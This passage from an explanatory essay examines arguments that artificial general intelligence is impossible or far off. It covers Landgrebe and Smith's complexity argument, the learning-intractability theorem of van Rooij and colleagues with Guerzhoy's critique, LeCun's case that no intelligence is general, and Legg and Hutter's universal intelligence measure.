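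They also object that a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history, and would not predict what will happen next in an open environment. But people can't predict that either. If a simulated brain received the same sights and sounds as a real one and responded in the same way, it would be as intelligent as the person whose brain it simulated.

### Whether AGI needs a copy of the brain

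Most critics dispute Premise 2, that engineers must emulate the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original from the same inputs. An emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail.

A language model trained on somebody's diary is an example of a simulation. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if someone asked it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, because the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

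Rapaport, an AI researcher at the same university as Smith, argues that AGI doesn't require emulating the brain. He likens Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. In his view, a machine only has to fall within the range of human abilities, not match a particular person, and there is no generic human brain to copy. Landgrebe and Smith had also demanded that driverless cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport questions this standard because human drivers don't meet it, and he proposes comparing the number of serious accidents instead.

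Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never asked for a perfect model. They say nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error. As Simon reports their definition, a model is "adequate" if its errors don't matter for the purpose at hand, so it doesn't have to be perfect. But this definition also supports Rapaport, because the purpose of AGI is to do what people can do, and a machine could do that without predicting any particular person's next move.

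Simon makes the same point with hurricanes. Meteorologists can build a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do, even though no one can forecast exactly which houses a given hurricane will hit next week. Perhaps no one will ever model a particular person so well that the model makes all the same choices, but a model that behaves like *some* intelligent person would still be possible.

The two sides also disagree about turbulence, the swirling flow of fluids that physicists have never fully described. Landgrebe and Smith treat it as one of the simplest complex systems, and take the difficulty of modeling it as a sign that modeling the brain is hopeless. Rapaport asks what turbulence has to do with cognition. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the blood vessels supplying the brain's neurons are full of it, and that electric currents spread through the brain in a similar way. But blood normally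 flows smoothly through vessels that small, and it's unclear why a machine would need to copy the flow of blood or currents to think. Turbulence is also a strange example for them, because engineers build aircraft that fly through it without being able to solve it in general.

### "No known mathematics"

Rapaport's other main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith shift between the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems and the stronger claim that no possible mathematics could. They assert the stronger claim and compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but they support it mostly by surveying existing methods and their failures. Well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion, but no comparable law rules out AGI, and Landgrebe and Smith give no impossibility proof like Turing's for the halting problem.

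They argue that the missing mathematics would have to be a bigger advance than calculus, and that great physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded such an advance would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

He also doubts that their survey is complete. They state that computers can handle three types of logic, and he names three more. AI researchers at the university where he and Smith both worked had studied one of these, relevance logic, for about forty years.

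Saba is much more sympathetic. He calls the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against general AI, and he agrees that no known mathematics describes the mind. But he objects to the word "never", because someone may yet discover the mathematics of mental processes.

Saba's second objection is stronger, because it would hold even if no one ever developed the mathematics needed to model the brain. People can build systems that they cannot model, which contradicts premise 3, that engineers need a predictive model of a system before they can build it. For example, a programmer can write a program that rewrites itself as it runs, even though there may be no way to predict what it will do. Language models are an even better example, because developers built them without being able to explain how they work.

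Landgrebe and Smith could answer that engineering means meeting requirements, and that nobody can promise to do that with a machine they can't predict. They would have a point about promises, and an anonymous reviewer draws this lesson in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), suggesting that complexity may rule out formal guarantees that an intelligent machine is safe, without ruling out building one.

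### How people manage

The argument may also rule out human intelligence. People have brains of limited size and learn from a limited past, and the world is as non-ergodic for them as for a computer, so their experience isn't a representative sample of the future either. If learning from the past cannot prepare a machine for what comes next, it should not prepare a person. Rapaport asks whether people are supposed to have some mysterious vital power that machines lack, a view Landgrebe and Smith can't accept as materialists.

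They answer that the human brain can respond adequately to a non-ergodic process without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. The brain is a complex system that evolved in a world full of other complex systems. A computer is a logic system with a fixed set of possible states, so they think it can never respond this way.

This describes the ability to cope with novelty without explaining it. Landgrebe and Smith's appeal to evolution also weakens their argument. Evolution favored brains that had done well in earlier environments, and those brains can also read books and drive cars, which no early human did. A process that draws only on the past can therefore produce something that copes with novelty. Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why natural selection can do this and training cannot.

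The difference between logic systems and complex ones doesn't clearly show that computers can't model the brain. Simon mentions the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Any computer, itself an orderly machine, can run the game, but often the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it.

Simon also doubts that people cope as well as the argument assumes. They don't know whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so they pack both sunscreen and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and voters sometimes elect con men. People do worse than someone with a perfect model of the world would, so they cope only in the sense that they muddle through with rules of thumb, which a computer can use too. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the reasoning Simon attacked has this flaw, but said it was his reconstruction,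 not their argument.

### Copying the brain anyway

Emulating the brain may be unnecessary for AGI, but if someone managed it, premise 4 would be false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives an argument that someone will:

1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that follow laws and interact in lawful ways.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
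3. If we emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level.
4. So there will be such AI before long, unless a disaster or a decision not to build it gets in the way.

"Before long" here means within centuries. Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain is a machine, but mostly because they define machines as logic systems, so their main disagreement with Chalmers is over premise 2. Chalmers supports that premise partly by claiming that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, which is open to their objection that the necessary equations and measurements are missing. He also relies on the steady progress of biology, which can be checked.

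Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that emulating a brain takes a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity and a working model that combines the two. Mapping has advanced the most. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and of several adult fruit flies. The cost of mapping each neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

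Recording neural activity is much further behind. No one has captured every individual signal from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Researchers have built virtual worms that reproduce particular behaviors and fly models that match the known activity of some circuits. They have also run simulations nearly the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, but with greatly simplified neurons.

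The state of emulation research partly supports Landgrebe and Smith. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for decades and still have no complete emulation of the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs, or how to work out what a neuron does from its wiring alone. But the obstacles they describe are mostly shortages of data, money and researchers, with fewer than 500 people worldwide working directly on the goal. They propose to find out which details matter by collecting complete data on worms, flies and fish. A faithful worm emulation would be a counterexample to the claim that no one can model an organism.

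Few experts expect whole-brain emulation of a human soon. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, reports the view that it will come in the distant future, or after AGI, if at all. One respondent cited the Human Brain Project, a European effort that ran from 2013 to 2023 and fell short of its ambitious goals. Chalmers's argument is therefore better evidence that AGI is possible than that it is near. The forecast that AGI will come before emulation also conflicts with Landgrebe and Smith's premise 2, since it implies that engineers can build AGI some other way.

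Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He admits that evolution may have needed a history too complicated to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. Luck is hard to rule out because only a planet where evolution had succeeded would have anyone to ask the question. Landgrebe and Smith object instead that a computer couldn't reproduce evolution, because nobody has a mathematical model of how it works. But Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on reproducing evolution. He also mentions machine learning as a possible route, and developers have since advanced it considerably without modeling either evolution or the brain.

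### The prediction

Landgrebe and Smith claim that no machine will *ever* be generally intelligent, so no failure of today's machines can prove them right. They acknowledge this, and that flaws in benchmarks do not show that AI lacks ability. But they also make a prediction that can be tested now. They expect that if evaluators keep writing new tests and keep them out of the training data, the results will show that models cannot handle sequences of words or symbols absent from that data.

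Taken literally, this claim is false. Suppose a writer has only ten reasonable choices for each word of a thirty-word sentence. That allows $10^{30}$ sentences, while even a very large training set contains only about $10^{13}$ or $10^{14}$ words. Most long sentences that people type into a chatbot are therefore absent from its training text, but it still answers them. A new proof of a previously unproved theorem was not in the training text either. Landgrebe and Smith themselves acknowledge that models achieve measurable, though lower, scores on tests designed to keep the answers out of training.

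They presumably mean sequences that differ from the training material in some deeper way than their exact wording. As evidence, they cite a 2025 study by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, in which the reasoning models of the time failed on puzzles above a certain complexity. On this reading the prediction is serious, but it needs a measure of how different a problem must be, which Landgrebe and Smith don't provide. Without one, a skeptic can always say that any problem a model solves must have resembled something it had seen.

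## The argument that learning human-level cognition is computationally intractable

Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible but have no theorem that rules it out. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, present a formal proof of a somewhat weaker claim. They accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a machine could therefore, in principle, think as people do. But they argue that nobody can produce such a machine by training it on examples of human behavior, because the training would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build a machine this way.

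### Hard problems and reductions

A problem is intractable if a computer could solve it in principle, but the time or other resources needed grow too fast for large cases to be feasible. Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. At a billion steps per second, a method that takes $n^3$ steps finishes in a thousandth of a second for an input of size 100, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about 40 trillion years.

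Some problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where anyone can check a finished grid but filling one in seems to require trying many possibilities. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P contains those it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no fast method, but no one has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. So if P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has a fast method.

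The usual way to prove that a new problem is hard is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for the new problem would also solve an old problem that is already known to be hard. For example, a calculator that can square numbers, add, subtract and divide by four can also multiply, because

$$a \times b = \frac{(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2}{4}.$$

For 7 × 5, this gives (144 − 4) ÷ 4 = 35. So if multiplying large numbers were intractable, squaring them would have to be intractable too. But this argument works only because the squaring button accepts every number. If it accepted only multiples of ten, it would not help with 7 × 5.

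### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues call the new problem AI-by-Learning. Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which pairs situations with things that people might do in them. A string of $n$ zeros and ones describes each situation, and another string describes each behavior. From these samples, Ingenia has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, such that

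$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n).$$

In this formula, $A(s)$ is what the program does in a randomly sampled situation $s$, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviors, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviors that a person might show in that situation. The fraction is therefore the success rate of random guessing. The program has to beat that rate by a "non-negligible" margin $\epsilon(n)$, which means the margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Training needs to succeed only with non-negligible probability $\delta(n)$.

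This is a very low bar. Suppose there are 16 possible behaviors, four of which a person might show, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. If situations are 100 bits long and the margin is $1/n^2$, or one in 10,000, then an AI only has to be right 25.01% of the time. If $\delta(n)$ is also $1/n^2$, training is allowed to fail 9,999 times out of 10,000.

Unlike real engineers, Ingenia also has data free of errors and sampling bias, can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and is guaranteed that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for companies that train on messy text from the internet.

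### The proof

The old problem in their reduction is Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. It has no special connection to people. A computer can sample pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a string of $n$ bits and $y$ is a single bit. It also receives a size limit $k$ and a promise that one of these is true:

- *Perfect:* some efficient program $M$ of size at most $k$ always predicts $y$ from $x$, so $\Pr[M(x) = y] = 1$.
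- *Chance:* every program of size at most $k$ is practically no better than a coin toss, so $\Pr[M(x) = y] \le \frac{1}{2} + 1/2^{\,n^{1-\delta}}$, where $\delta$ is now a constant between 0 and 1.

The computer has to decide which of the two cases is true. If $n$ is 10,000 and $\delta$ is ½, a program can beat a coin toss by at most $1/2^{100}$ in the second case, which is too small to detect.

Data that follow a rule perfectly can be hard to tell from noise, because even a short rule can scramble its input so thoroughly that the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the rule. Trying every program to find the rule is infeasible, since there are $2^{100}$ strings of just 100 bits.

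The proof supposes that a fast learning method for AI-by-Learning exists, and uses it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as the right behavior, and set $K = k$.
2. Run the learning method on samples from this instance to get a program $A$.
3. Test $A$ on new samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
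5. If the best program beats 50% by a non-negligible margin, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, each run has at least a small probability of finding a program that does better than chance. If that probability is one in 10,000, for example, the probability that 100,000 runs all fail is about one in 22,000. If no good program exists, the learning method cannot find one, so with enough testing the procedure will almost certainly answer "chance". Every step is fast, so the whole procedure would be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Hirahara proved that no such method exists, so there can be no fast method for AI-by-Learning either.

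### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human but is nowhere near it. They argue that these systems will behave wrongly in exponentially many situations however much they improve, and that anyone who finds one very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They also reject claims that AGI is inevitable, because knowing that a search will succeed in practice requires a fast method that is sure to find the target, and they think they have proved that no such method exists.

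Van Rooij and colleagues apply the same reasoning to building AGI one domain at a time. If engineers could quickly model each human capacity and combine the models, they would have a fast way to build AGI. So either the modeling or the combining must be intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues think that even a single capacity such as language or reasoning is out of reach, because people can use it in an unlimited range of situations. They don't count chess as such a capacity, because it has a fixed board and a small set of rules.

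In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest restate their theorem for psychologists, some of whom want to use AI systems in place of human participants in experiments. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. They also warn against treating an AI system as a theory of the mind, since predicting behavior doesn't explain it. People used tables to predict the tides long before anyone knew what caused them. This warning is sensible whether or not the theorem applies to people.

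They also argue that cognitive science cannot be automated. They base this partly on an earlier result by Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *How hard is cognitive science?*, that working out a system's internal processes from its behavior is computationally intractable.

According to a footnote in the preprint, AI may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", but not across domains in general. This is the prediction that AI will stay domain-specific, which the preprint supports with a theorem. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that companies will not get close to human-level cognition, even with astronomical resources.

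It is hard to believe the 2024 paper's claim that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard of doing slightly better than random guessing. Suppose the behavior is a typed reply of 20 letters and spaces. There are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ such strings, and hardly any are English, let alone sensible answers to a question. A language model that usually gives sensible answers therefore beats random guessing by an enormous margin.

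Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem is about what happens as situations become increasingly complex, so success on ordinary questions doesn't refute it. That is correct, but the theorem doesn't establish how complex a situation has to be before learning becomes infeasible. People only deal with situations of limited complexity, so that point might lie beyond anything they encounter.

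### Telling bright images from dark ones

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto points out a more basic problem with the step that runs the learning method on data from Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof assumes that the method can learn from human behavior. It doesn't follow that the method can learn from any other data, just as a button that squares multiples of ten may not square 12.

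To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behavior in it with tasks that computers can already learn. His main example is recognizing objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos. The proof would also imply that this task is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. Perhaps the task is intractable and the networks succeeded anyway, so he also gives an example of a task that is clearly tractable.

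Suppose $\mathcal{D}$ pairs each image with the label "bright" if its average pixel intensity is at least 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, and "dark" otherwise. Assume a fast method can learn these labels from examples. Given any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, we could treat its strings as images and its bits as labels, run the method many times, test the resulting programs, and use the best one to decide between "perfect" and "chance". This would be a fast method for an intractable problem, so learning to tell bright images from dark ones must be intractable.

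But learning to tell bright images from dark ones is easy. A learner can average the pixel intensities of each example and put a cutoff between the brightest "dark" image and the darkest "bright" one. An image with four pixels of 200, 180, 90 and 150 has an average of 155, so it is classified as bright if the cutoff is lower than that. This learner does very well on images labeled by brightness, but it would be useless on the scrambled bits of Perfect-vs-Chance.

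The error comes from using $\mathcal{D}$ for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behavior. In the proof, it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and their appendix requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof can work with that requirement, but AI-by-Learning then becomes the problem of learning any efficiently computable rule from examples. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have long known that some such rules are unlearnable, and cites a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant.

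Human behavior is much more orderly than an arbitrary distribution. Chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and people rarely produce random strings of letters. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data and a low standard for success, but they also made it harder by requiring her method to cope with every distribution. The real task could therefore be easier than hers.

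### Hard in the worst case

A proof of NP-hardness shows that no fast method solves every input (assuming P ≠ NP), but many inputs may still be easy. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together. SAT is NP-hard, but its special case 2-SAT, in which each condition offers only two options, can be solved quickly.

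Suppose someone is planning a dinner with these conditions:

- Ann comes or Ben comes.
- Ann stays away or Ben comes.
- Ben stays away or Cara comes.

If Ben stayed away, the first condition would require Ann to come and the second would require her to stay away. So Ben has to come, and the third condition then requires Cara to come too. When a condition has only two options, ruling out one forces the other, and a computer can follow these forced choices quickly through thousands of conditions. With three options, ruling out one still leaves a choice, and the number of combinations can grow very rapidly. The fact that SAT is NP-hard doesn't show that a particular guest list is hard to settle, because the list might have an easy structure like this one.

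Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, writes that the proof shows some efficiently sampleable functions are not learnable by systems like language models. This result relies on the standard assumptions that P ≠ NP and that a similar claim holds for computers that use random numbers. So every fast learning method fails on some distribution, though the distribution may differ from method to method. Van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that human behavior is a distribution on which every fast method fails, or even one on which the methods companies use now fail. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behavior is learnable, and he agrees with them that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

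Worst-case hardness often matters less in practice than it might seem. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) observes that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while encryption remains unbroken. Encryption has held up because its designers look for problems that are hard in typical cases. Nobody designed human behavior to be hard to predict, and people who want to cooperate have good reason to make themselves fairly predictable.

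### What a repaired proof would need

Van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem in 2026 without addressing this objection. The nearest thing to an answer, which Guerzhoy finds in the original paper and in a post by van Rooij on X, is that $\mathcal{D}$ is not completely arbitrary, because a computer has to be able to sample it efficiently. He replies that this restriction is far too weak. It still allows distributions full of strings that no person would produce, and one generated by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way nobody knows how to reverse.

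Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would have to overcome three difficulties, one of which is defining "human-like" precisely. A theorem about the distribution of human behavior requires a mathematical description of that distribution, and none exists. Even a perfect description of one distribution would not be enough. If human thought is a computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then some program produces human behavior, and a "learning method" that ignored its data and printed that program would be fast. Nobody knows how to write that program, but the usual definition of intractability requires that no fast method exists, known or unknown. A repaired proof would therefore have to show that no single fast method can handle a range of human-like distributions.

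Defenders of the theorem also have to show that some unlearnable part of human behavior is worth learning. They could point out that people with pen and paper can follow any algorithm, including a hash function, so some human behavior is as scrambled as anything in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy answers that people can't hold much in their heads, so they write down the intermediate steps. If the training data include those steps, the rule may be much easier to learn. Without them, the task can become unnatural. For example, no learner can predict a message encrypted with a secret random key, but that is not an interesting failure of AI. And if people only follow algorithms already published as code, that code could be in the training data.

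A repaired proof would also have to show that no inductive bias makes human behavior learnable in a feasible amount of time. An inductive bias is a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others that fit the same data. No learner is best at every possible problem, but one with the right bias can be very good at a particular problem. Convolutional networks, for example, are easy to train on photos because their design suits the structure of natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find a suitable bias for human behavior, but knows of no proof that they can't.

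In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument that, like Chalmers's, starts from the fact that nature produced people. If producing creatures that can talk is intractable for any physical process when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP. This is a fair reply to the claim in van Rooij and colleagues' abstract that *creating* human-level cognition is intractable. It is weaker against their theorem, which is about learning from samples of human behavior, because evolution had no such samples.

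Children are a better counterexample, because they do learn largely from the people around them. They are born with biases that suit the task and learn to talk within a few years. Complexity theory gives no reason to think that engineers will never find biases as good as a child's, though skeptics can still argue this on other grounds.

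## The argument that no intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks people are not general intelligences. Children learn to talk because they are born with biases that suit the task, and he thinks something similar is true of everything people do well. In his view, evolution fitted people to certain kinds of problem, and they are bad at the rest. If he is right, "artificial general intelligence" is a bad name for a machine that matches people.

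LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that the idea of general intelligence was "complete BS" and that our own generality was an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Two months later Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who include LeCun, gave the full argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. It goes roughly like this:

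1. No learner can be good at every problem.
2. So every intelligence, including ours, is specialized for some range of problems.
3. Resources are limited, so a system that concentrates on fewer problems will be better at them.
4. So AI researchers should aim for specialists that learn quickly, not for general intelligence.

LeCun is an unusual skeptic. He told James Manyika of Google in a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), that he has no doubt machines will someday be as intelligent as people in all domains, and that he objects only to the word "general". He also thinks that people who expect AGI within a year or two are delusional, but his reason is that he considers language models the wrong method. The claim that people are specialists doesn't imply that human-level AI is far off, since a specialist should, if anything, be easier to match than a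 universal genius.

Only the third step, about specialists outperforming generalists, gives any reason to expect AI to stay domain-specific.

### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

People usually call human intelligence general either because an ordinary adult can do many different things, such as planning a trip, climbing stairs and thinking about abstract ideas, or because a person can specialize in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because the tasks that count toward generality are ones that people can do.

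Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. He is extraordinary compared with other people but weak compared with a computer, and writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult. They conclude that people are bad at chess and that we admire Carlsen because we judge him by human standards. LeCun often points out that a $30 gadget can beat you at chess. He says people lack the memory to keep track of enough possible moves. Walking is hard for machines but feels easy to us because our ancestors' survival depended on it.

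The example shows that people are not the best at everything, but generality is about breadth. A decathlete who loses the 100 meters to a sprinter is still an all-round athlete. Chess is also an awkward example for anyone who thinks people can adapt only to tasks that mattered in evolution, since our distant ancestors did not need it to survive. They did not need reading or calculus either. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that these activities draw on older abilities such as vision and planning. That is probably true, but it would mean that evolution prepared us for an enormous range of tasks.

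Demis Hassabis made a similar point in reply to LeCun. He found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

LeCun also argues that people think they are general because they only notice problems they can imagine. He told an audience at Columbia University that people are highly specialized and that he hates the term AGI, according to Columbia Engineering. Such blind spots are hard to rule out. But people can use mathematics to describe, quite precisely, problems they would be very bad at solving, and LeCun's best argument relies on doing so.

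### No free lunch

Suppose a learner has to predict whether a certain kind of plank breaks under loads of 10, 20 and 30 kilograms. Each answer is yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of answers, or functions. The learner sees the answers for 10 and 30 kilograms and must guess the one for 20.

Once a learner has seen two of the three answers, exactly two patterns fit, and they disagree about the missing answer. For example, if the plank holds at 10 and breaks at 30, the full pattern could be no-no-yes or no-yes-yes. So if all eight patterns are equally likely, every rule for guessing the missing answer is right half the time, no better than a coin toss.

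This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. If all possible ways of labeling things yes or no count equally, every learner gets an average of 50% of unseen cases right. In another version of the theorem, every learner does badly on some problem on which a different learner does well.

Someone who knows about planks would not consider all eight patterns equally likely, because a plank that breaks under 10 kilograms will also break under 20. That leaves only the four patterns in which the answer never goes from yes back to no as the load increases. A sensible rule might be to predict the same answer as the two known ones if they agree, and yes if they differ.

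| Does it break at 10, 20 and 30 kg? | Possible for a plank? | Guess for 20 kg | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | yes | no | right |
| no, no, yes | yes | yes | wrong |
| no, yes, yes | yes | yes | right |
| yes, yes, yes | yes | yes | right |
| no, yes, no | no | no | wrong |
| yes, no, no | no | yes | wrong |
| yes, yes, no | no | yes | right |
| yes, no, yes | no | yes | wrong |

The rule is right in three of the four cases that can happen with planks, but in only one of the other four. It is therefore right in half of all eight cases, as the theorem requires.

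The rule's preference for steady patterns is an inductive bias. The two observed answers are equally compatible with a yes and a no, so the preference doesn't come from them. It works for planks because planks do follow steady patterns. But soup may well taste bad with 10 grams of salt, good with 20 and bad with 30. Given the answers for 10 and 30 grams, the same rule would predict that 20 grams tastes bad too.

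LeCun concludes that there can never be a completely general intelligence. If "completely general" means better than chance on average over every conceivable problem, the theorem proves him right, and it applies to people, computers and any other species.

### Counting what a brain can represent

Goldfeder and colleagues add that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

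Take black-and-white pictures of 8 × 8 pixels, which are about big enough to show one letter of the alphabet. There are $2^{64}$ of them, or about 18 billion billion. A function that answers yes or no for each picture, such as "is this an A?", is one of $2^{2^{64}}$ possibilities. Now suppose generously that a brain has $10^{15}$ connections and that each stores 10 bits. The brain then has at most $2^{10^{16}}$ different settings, and each setting gives at most one function. The share of functions that it could represent is therefore no more than

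$$\frac{2^{10^{16}}}{2^{2^{64}}} \approx \frac{1}{2^{1.8 \times 10^{19}}}.$$

The denominator on the right has more than five billion billion digits. A computer with a hundred times the brain's storage would hardly change the result.

This is correct but matters much less than it seems to. A typical function that the brain can't represent has no pattern, like a list of 18 billion billion coin tosses, one for each picture, and the only way to describe it is to write out the whole list. Nearly all possible functions are like this, because fewer than one string of bits in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself. The function "is this an A?" has a short description, and brains represent it easily.

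Generality depends on the share of useful problems that a system can handle, which can't be measured by counting all possible functions. A public library likewise lacks nearly every possible sequence of letters, but this hardly matters to readers because almost all the missing sequences are gibberish. LeCun himself remarks that any measure of complexity will class almost everything as random. He takes this as a reason to think intelligence must be specialized, but it could equally suggest that a system loses very little by specializing in the non-random part.

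### General or universal

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialize to some extent in what it learns. But he called brains "extremely general", because an architecture like the brain's could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He wrote that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines in this respect.

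Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two kinds of intelligence and think people have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, actual people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

The skeptics have the stronger argument about Turing machines. With enough memory, the cheap chip in a chess gadget could run any program, but nobody would call the gadget a general intelligence. A machine that can run every program also can't necessarily learn to find the right one. Hassabis's standard for generality is therefore too easy to meet. But LeCun's standard is too hard, since nothing finite could meet it. If we adopted it, we couldn't use "general" to describe the obvious difference between Carlsen and a program that only plays chess.

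Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Marcus Hutter had already worked out a measure that makes this difference exact. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a maze or anything else that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. The score of an agent $\pi$ is

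$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many. They favored simple ones because they regard Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as part of intelligence.

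An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of $2^{-10}$, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of $2^{-30}$. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the first environment and nothing elsewhere scores ½ × $2^{-10}$, or about 0.0005. An agent that earns all the possible reward in the second and nothing elsewhere scores $2^{-30}$, or about one billionth. The first score is roughly 500,000 times higher. Because of this weighting, Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, below that of a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards.

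AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, is at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, though no computer could run it. People fall somewhere between the top and the bottom. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments, but they call the brain "quite specialised" because so much of it processes information from the human senses, and they suspect that the human score may not be very high.

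Generality comes in degrees, so LeCun is right that people are not universal, and Hassabis is right that this doesn't make them narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no machine with finite resources could do well in so many environments. But this objection treats the definition as a target, when it can be used as a scale to measure how general a system is even if no system could reach the top.

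Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score on this scale, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. An environment's simplicity also depends somewhat on the programming language used to describe it, and Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their attempt to cover a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

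Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no way of weighting tasks is the correct one. On his account, a system is general only relative to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a way of scoring them, and a budget of time, memory and data. Without these, he says, the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined rather than false. He also holds that people satisfy no formal notion of generality. But they could easily satisfy his if the tasks were those of ordinary human life.

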